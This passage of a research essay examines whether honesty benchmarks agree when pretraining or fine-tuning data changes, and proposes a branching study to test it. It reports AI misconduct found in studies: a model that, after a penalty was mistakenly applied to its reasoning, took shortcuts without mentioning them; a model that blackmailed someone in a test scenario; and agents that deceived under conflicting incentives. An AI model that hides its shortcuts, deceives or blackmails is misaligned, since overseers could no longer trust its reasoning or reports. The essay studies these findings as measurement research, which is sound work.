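The first row is the rate at which the model disowned wrong answers minus the rate at which it disowned correct ones. The untrained model also scored only about 5 points. On the hidden-objective tasks, the model trained on supplied errors again scored far higher, but the supplied errors made it much less accurate. For comparison, the original model got 9% of the factual questions wrong when asked again, although the study's introduction gives this figure as nearly zero.

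Which dataset looks better therefore depends on the test. The dataset with supplied errors looks better on a test of admissions, but the one with the model's own errors would look better on a test of truthfulness. A single score that combined the two tests could favour either dataset, depending on the weights.

A natural explanation is that models believe their own mistakes, so calling them false is not an honest admission. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by separating mistakes the model made only occasionally from those it made most of the time. Training on either set led to nearly the same performance on hidden objectives. This does not fit well with the earlier result about beliefs, and the cause remains unclear. Both studies used only GPT-4.1, and most of the follow-up's results come from one training run per condition.

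### Bad advice and two tests of deception

*Spilling the Beans* tested whether good data has broad effects, and *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* tested the same for bad data. The second paper used MASK and another benchmark, DeceptionBench. Unlike MASK, DeceptionBench also uses the model's written reasoning, and counts a reply as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the model's belief but the final answer contradicts it.

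In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical advice that was correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong. The table shows its results on two parts of MASK, where higher scores mean more honesty, and on DeceptionBench, where lower scores mean more honesty.

| Medical advice in the training data | MASK, providing facts | MASK, disinformation | DeceptionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.5 | 85.6 | 17.8 |
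| Subtly wrong | 32.1 | 97.6 | 15.6 |
| Severely wrong | 32.5 | 98.4 | 22.8 |

The subtly wrong advice made the model far less honest according to the first column, but more honest according to the second. DeceptionBench shows little change. It has only about 180 items, so a difference of five points could easily be chance.

The disagreement within MASK is too large to be noise, and it appeared elsewhere too. When Qwen3-32B learned from subtly wrong mathematics instead of correct mathematics, its score for providing facts fell from 37.6 to 20.1, while its score on disinformation rose from 36.8 to 83.2. The scores may have moved in opposite directions because MASK doesn't count evasion as lying, so a model that stopped producing usable disinformation would score well, but this is a guess.

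Mixing a little bad advice into ordinary training data also worsened the result on MASK but not on DeceptionBench. When 5% of the data was bad medical advice, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct scored 44.2 on MASK for providing facts, compared with 62.8 without it. Its deception rate on DeceptionBench went from 25.7% to 21.1%, a slight improvement that is again within the range of chance, so a researcher using only that test would have had no reason to flag the data as harmful.

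Fine-tuning on the misaligned datasets also lowered a third measure, models' willingness to admit ignorance on BeHonest's unanswerable questions, consistent with the fall on factual questions. So bad data can affect several honesty tests at once, though which ones seems to depend on the model and the data.

### When removing data changes little

A data change can also have no effect even on the test used to choose it. Rosser, Lee and colleagues applied a low-compute form of post-training to a midtrained OLMo 3 7B, using about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours of the resulting assistant, including bold formatting, arguing both sides of a question, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with several attribution methods, then retrained without the top 10% or 25%.

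With few exceptions, removing the examples ranked as most responsible for a behaviour reduced it no more than removing random examples did. The main exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% ranked as most responsible for such phrases did not make the model use them less often. Stripping the bold formatting from every example did not change how many answers used bold.

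The methods can work. In a separate trial, Rosser and colleagues trained the model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made 18.7% of its replies misaligned. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| How they chose the examples to remove | Misaligned replies afterwards |
|---|---|
| At random | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 12.2% |
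| Similarity of activations | 6.1% |
| Probe | 2.7% |
| Another language model's judgement | 0% |

Filtering can work when a behaviour comes from a distinct block of data, although even then influence functions barely beat random removal. Filtering probably worked poorly in the main experiment because most of the seven behaviours did not come from such a block. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of them. Rosser and colleagues suspect that midtraining had already given the model an assistant-like character with these behaviours, and that almost any later training on conversations could bring it out. Removal worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint without midtraining.

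The seven behaviours do not include honesty, and this data is not pretraining data. However, honesty could well be part of the same bundle of assistant-like habits. If so, an attribution method would still rank post-training examples, but removing the top ones might have no effect. In that case, the ranking would be misleading even if the honesty test were valid.

### A better score with less disclosure

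A score can also improve a lot while disclosure gets worse, which is more worrying. This happened in a training accident at Google, described in its October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid it by not writing about shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in discussed shortcuts didn't mean that the model took fewer overall.

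This experiment changed the training signal without adding or removing documents, so it too is indirect evidence about pretraining data, but the measurement problem would be the same. If f counted the shortcuts mentioned in a model's reasoning, text that trained the model to stop mentioning them would score the same as text that trained it to stop taking them. Only the figure for unmentioned shortcuts distinguishes the two.

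## A study that could decide the question

Most experiments on changed training data compared a handful of models on one or two tests, too few to calculate how closely the effects on different honesty tests agree. To measure this, a study would train many models, each with a different change to the pretraining data, give them all the same tests, and correlate the effects. Each case in the analysis would be a change to the data, rather than a model as in studies of released models.

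### From a corpus to a table of effects

The study would have six steps.

1. Divide the corpus into groups of similar text, such as customer-service transcripts, product manuals, fact-checking articles and crime fiction.
2. Start a branch for each group from the same pretraining checkpoint, and continue training on the usual mixture with extra text from that group. Train a control branch on the usual mixture for the same number of tokens.
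3. Train another set of branches with each group removed, and analyse these separately. Removing a group may have a large effect even if adding more of it has almost none.
4. Put every branch through identical post-training, saving the model after each stage.
5. Measure honesty, accuracy and harmlessness, each by multiple choice, judged dialogue and agent tasks.
6. Subtract the control's scores from each branch's scores, and correlate the differences.

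If θ_g is the branch for group g, θ_0 is the control, P is the post-training and f_j is the score on test j, the effect is

e(g, j) = f_j(P(θ_g)) − f_j(P(θ_0))

The effects of adding each of the 24 groups form a table with a row for each group and a column for each of the nine tests. Correlating the columns gives a nine-by-nine matrix, which researchers can interpret using Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Of its 36 distinct correlations, nine are between tests of the same property in different formats, nine are between tests of different properties in the same format, and 18 are between tests that share neither. Correlations don't show average effects, so two tests could correlate at nearly 1 even if every group raised one score and lowered the other. Researchers should therefore publish the table of effects as well.

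If the groups differ mainly in quality, better text may raise all nine scores and make the tests seem to agree. The study therefore needs some groups that should affect honesty more than accuracy, such as transcripts in which an assistant admits a product's faults, and others that should affect accuracy more than honesty, such as manuals.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) already used a small version of this design to study refusal. They started six branches from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each branch on 500 million tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques. They then applied the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO to all six.

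After fine-tuning, the branches refused harmful requests about equally often. During DPO, which did not target safety, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web branch but by only 24.0 points in the safety branch. A researcher who stopped testing after fine-tuning would have missed this difference, so the larger study should test every branch at several stages. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) does this for safety, testing models after pretraining, after standard post-training, and after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics.

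The order of the data also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders, and refusal on one test fell by 2.6 points when the safety text came last and by 12.7 points when it came first. Short branches therefore estimate the effect of adding text at one point in training.

### The nine tests

Here is one possible set, using the shop example.

| | Multiple choice | Judged dialogue | Agent task |
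|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Choosing a reply when the shop wants a sale | Talking to a customer when the shop wants a sale | Handling a refund when the truth costs the shop money |
| Accuracy | Neutral questions about products | Similar questions in open conversation | Finding and recording product details |
| Harmlessness | Choosing whether to help with harmful and harmless requests | Replying to such requests | Carrying out such requests with tools |

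All three honesty tests should compare the model's behaviour against its own neutral answers, so that knowing about a product, such as a kettle, doesn't raise its score. Each test should collect its own neutral answers, about different products from the other tests. Otherwise, misreading one of the model's beliefs could affect all three scores and make the tests seem to agree. An internal measure could serve as a fourth method.

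The agent test could be modelled on KnownLieBench, from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). It checks whether the agent knows what someone is entitled to, in tasks where the company would prefer a different outcome. In experiments that changed the post-training of Llama models, the knowledge score stayed between 0.67 and 0.73, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain any large change in deception.

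The harmlessness tests include harmless requests so that a model can't score well by refusing indiscriminately. Lu and colleagues' safety branch refused more harmless requests than the web branch did, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' outputs were. Researchers also have to check the training text for test questions. In Lu and colleagues' study, 196 of the 1,000 prompts in one refusal test overlapped with the sources of the safety text, and they removed them from their main results.

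### Five claims about data

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues separate five kinds of claim that people make from attribution results. Each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| These documents contributed to the score | Influence estimates for a stated metric and a stated data change | Whether similar documents would help in future training |
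| This feature of the documents explains their contribution | A comparison with rival explanations, such as shared phrases | Whether the model really depends on that feature |
| The relationship predicts new results | Correct predictions on evidence that played no part in finding it | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Changing the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change and includes side effects | Whether the explanation is right, and whether the change works elsewhere |
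| The data shaped the model's computation in this way | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to choose next |

The branches mainly provide evidence for the fourth claim. Researchers don't have to establish the five claims in order, since a data change can help before anyone understands why. All five are about the metric f, and "honesty" can replace "the score" in any of them only if the matrix supports that substitution.

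Matlin and colleagues also want the final evaluation to use task formats that were not used in the attribution queries. A researcher could calculate influence scores from the multiple-choice honesty test alone, predict which groups will improve honesty, and check those predictions on the dialogue and agent tests. This guards against mistaking text that makes a model better at multiple choice for text that makes it more honest. The researcher should then repeat the exercise using each of the other formats as the query, because one test may predict the others better than they predict it.

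### When the extra text teaches facts

Suppose one group consists of consumer-advice articles, and adding it has the effects below. The numbers are invented. Higher scores are better on every test, and each effect has a 95% interval of ±2 points.

| Test | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions | +4 |
| Accuracy | +5 |
| Honesty under pressure | 0 |
| Calibration | +1 |

The researcher can claim that adding this amount of consumer advice made the model more accurate and less likely to repeat misconceptions. These results don't show that it made the model more honest, because accuracy could explain the whole improvement on the misconception test. If each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 points on that test across the other 23 groups, a 5-point gain in accuracy would predict a gain of exactly 4 points.

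The zero also does not prove that the articles left honesty unchanged. The interval allows for a change of up to 2 points in either direction, and opposing changes could cancel out. For example, suppose the model had a settled belief on 60% of MASK questions and lied on 30% of those. If the articles raised the first share to 70% and lowered the second to 26%, the overall lying rate would stay at about 18%.

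The change in calibration is within the margin of error. Even if it were real, it might not be much of an improvement. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 80% has a gap of 10 points. If its accuracy rose to 75% and the gap narrowed to 9 points, its average confidence would have risen to 84%, almost as large an increase as the one in accuracy.

### How many data changes, and how many runs

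With 24 data changes, an observed correlation of 0.5 between the effects on two honesty tests has a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 0.75, so a study of that size couldn't distinguish a weak correlation from a strong one. If the effects average zero and are jointly normal, the two tests give opposite results on whether a data change helps or harms in 46% of cases when the correlation is 0.12, and in 23% when it is 0.75. With 100 changes, the interval narrows to about 0.34 to 0.63.

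Comparing two correlations is harder still. Suppose the two honesty tests correlate at 0.5 with each other and each correlates at 0.3 with an accuracy test. With 24 changes, the gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance, and with 100 it would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Averaging over several pairs of tests would help.

Adding more data changes doesn't remove errors that the tests share. One training run may happen to go better than another and raise both scores, even if the data change did nothing. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, analysed the same problem in product experiments for Netflix. Adapted to this study, with m runs per branch and a shared control, their result is that the covariance of the estimated effects is on average

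true covariance + covariance of the run-to-run noise / m

Adding more data changes doesn't shrink the second term. Suppose the true effects on two tests are unrelated and vary as much between groups as scores vary between runs of the same branch. If the noise in the two scores correlates at 0.8, the estimated effects will correlate at 0.4 with one run per branch and at 0.2 with three.

The remedy is to compare the two tests on different runs. Bibaut and colleagues do this by leaving out one observation at a time. Here, the researcher could pair the honesty effect from one run with the accuracy effect from another, then average over all pairs. Pairing a test with itself in the same way shows how reliable its estimated effects are.

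The study also has to repeat the pretraining, not just the stages after it. Lu and colleagues used three random seeds for fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation, but this doesn't capture variation in the 500 million tokens of extra pretraining. Matlin and colleagues suggest at least three independent pretraining runs for each condition. In a branching study, every branch also inherits any peculiarities of the shared checkpoint, so it would be sensible to repeat a few branches from another checkpoint.

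### Cost and shortcuts

Three runs for each of 24 groups and a control make 75 branches. At 500 million tokens per branch, that is 37.5 billion tokens, fewer than Lu and colleagues' starting checkpoint had already been trained on. But in their study, the safety branch's advantage across all prompts fell from 9.1 points when the extra text equalled about 1% of earlier training to 0.5 points when it equalled about 0.01%.

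For a model like the ones Tice and colleagues trained, 1% would be 5.5 billion tokens per branch. They paid about $35,000 per model. At that rate, the 75 branches would cost roughly $26,000, and a study with 100 groups about $106,000. Post-training, testing and the removal branches would cost extra. Researchers could start with Tice and colleagues' models, but there are far too few of them for a useful matrix.

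Every shortcut requires an assumption, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) sorts these assumptions by the kind of validity they put at risk. An estimate has statistical validity if it is reliable, and internal validity if it reflects a real causal effect. External validity means the effect carries over to the model of interest, and construct validity here means the cheaper experiment still addresses the original question.

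| Shortcut | Main assumption | Validity most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use smaller models | Data have the same or predictable effects on larger ones | External |
| Fine-tune or train briefly instead of pretraining again | The cheaper data change has the same effect | Construct |
| Replace agent tasks with a cheaper test | The cheaper test shows the same effect | Construct |
| Compare models that already exist | Nothing else explains both their data and their scores | Internal, with statistical and external risks |
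| Combine experiments in one run | They don't affect one another's results | Internal |

König and colleagues take the original benchmark as given, so their framework doesn't cover whether an honesty test measures honesty in the first place.

Small models are probably a bad choice here, even though they cost less to train. Lu and colleagues' billion-parameter safety branch scored about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. If a model can't complete an agent task whatever data it is trained on, its score will stay near the minimum in every branch, and correlations with that score will be mostly noise. The honesty tests would then seem to disagree because the model was too weak. Running all nine tests on the control branch first would reveal this problem, as well as any test on which scores were already near the maximum.

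Grafting avoids repeating post-training. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) train a base model on new documents and add the resulting parameter changes to a model that has already been post-trained. This does less damage than training the post-trained model directly on those documents. After direct training on documents about an unrelated behaviour, Qwen3-14B gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, compared with 18% for the grafted model and 3% for the original. Such damage would interfere with any honesty test that relies on the model's beliefs.

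But grafting leaves out how post-training would have changed the effect. In one test, a 120-billion-parameter model had the chance to blackmail someone. After midtraining on documents about good values and then supervised fine-tuning, it did so in 31.5% of runs, compared with 37% for the control. The grafted version did so in 1.2%. Grafting can also miss effects. When Nutter and colleagues trained the post-trained model directly on bad medical advice in chat format, it gave misaligned replies 15% of the time, but it almost never did when they grafted the change at normal strength. They recommend grafting to find the direction of an effect before real midtraining, but the medical advice result suggests caution even about that.

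### Several experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, saved more computation by running ten experiments in one training run of 210 billion tokens, changing only 1.8% of the data. One experiment added facts about invented entities, and another added synthetic mathematics problems. The experiments barely affected overall performance. On 10,000 benchmark questions outside the experiments, accuracy was 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for a similar model trained without the experiments.

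This approach works only if each experiment's result has the same distribution whether or not the others are present. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for interactions by training an existing checkpoint for 100 steps with data from one experiment, which made up about 1% of the text, and then measuring the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment's data, and once for all the data together. They also trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any experimental data to measure the normal variation in scores.

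They found no significant interactions among the nine experiments they could test this way. The tenth required certain texts to be absent throughout training, which 100 steps couldn't imitate. The method did detect interactions between ordinary benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

A broad trait such as honesty is harder to study this way. The invented facts and the mathematics problems each had a separate outcome, but all 24 text groups could affect the same honesty scores. If one run included all of them and honesty rose by 6 points, the researcher couldn't tell how much each had contributed. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when experiments target similar behaviours. Their 100-step test also runs before post-training, so it could miss interactions that appear only afterwards.

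One compromise is to include a random half of the groups in each of many runs and estimate each group's effect by regression. Every run then provides information about every group, but the method works only if the effects are roughly additive. They might not be if, for example, transcripts of honest admissions help only a model that has learned enough from manuals to recognise its errors.

### Predictions to write down first

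Researchers should commit to how they will interpret the matrix before they see it, or almost any pattern could seem to confirm the view they started with. The correlation of 0.8 used below is a judgement about how much error is acceptable. At that level, two tests would still give opposite answers about whether a data change raised or lowered honesty in roughly one case in five.

| Result | View it favours |
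|---|---|
| One honesty test's effects correlate at 0.8 or more with those on honesty tests in the other formats, and clearly less with accuracy and harmlessness | One good test is enough |
| Honesty tests agree moderately with one another and less with the other tests, and an average of several predicts a new honesty test better than any one of them | A validated set is needed |
| Behavioural tests agree with one another but classify deliberate concealment as honest error | Behaviour alone can't show honesty |
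| Each honesty test gives reliable effects, but the tests don't agree | The tests measure several properties, which need separate names |

The third result requires training a few extra models to learn a fact and conceal it, without using the formats of the nine tests. If the honesty tests detect the concealment, that is evidence against the third view for lies of this kind. If they classify it as an honest mistake but an internal measure detects it, that supports the third view. Unreliable effects would not support any of the views. If the pattern changed between stages of post-training, each stage would need its own conclusion.

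### What a researcher with one test can claim

Until someone runs such a study, a researcher who has changed the data and measured the result on one test could defend a statement like this:

Training on 5.5 billion tokens of consumer advice instead of the usual mixture late in pretraining raised the post-trained model's MASK score by 3 points (95% interval 1 to 5, three runs). The effect on other honesty tests is unknown.

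If the researcher has influence estimates but hasn't retrained the model, the claim has to be weaker:

> Influence estimates suggest that giving these documents slightly more weight in pretraining would make the base model more likely to produce the honest replies in this test. Retraining has not confirmed this, and the effect on other honesty tests is unknown.

Both statements include the test, the data change and the stage of the model. If the test supports it, a plain description of the behaviour is even better, such as "the assistant made fewer false claims about products". The title and summary should use the same wording, since people choosing data for the next training run may read only those parts.
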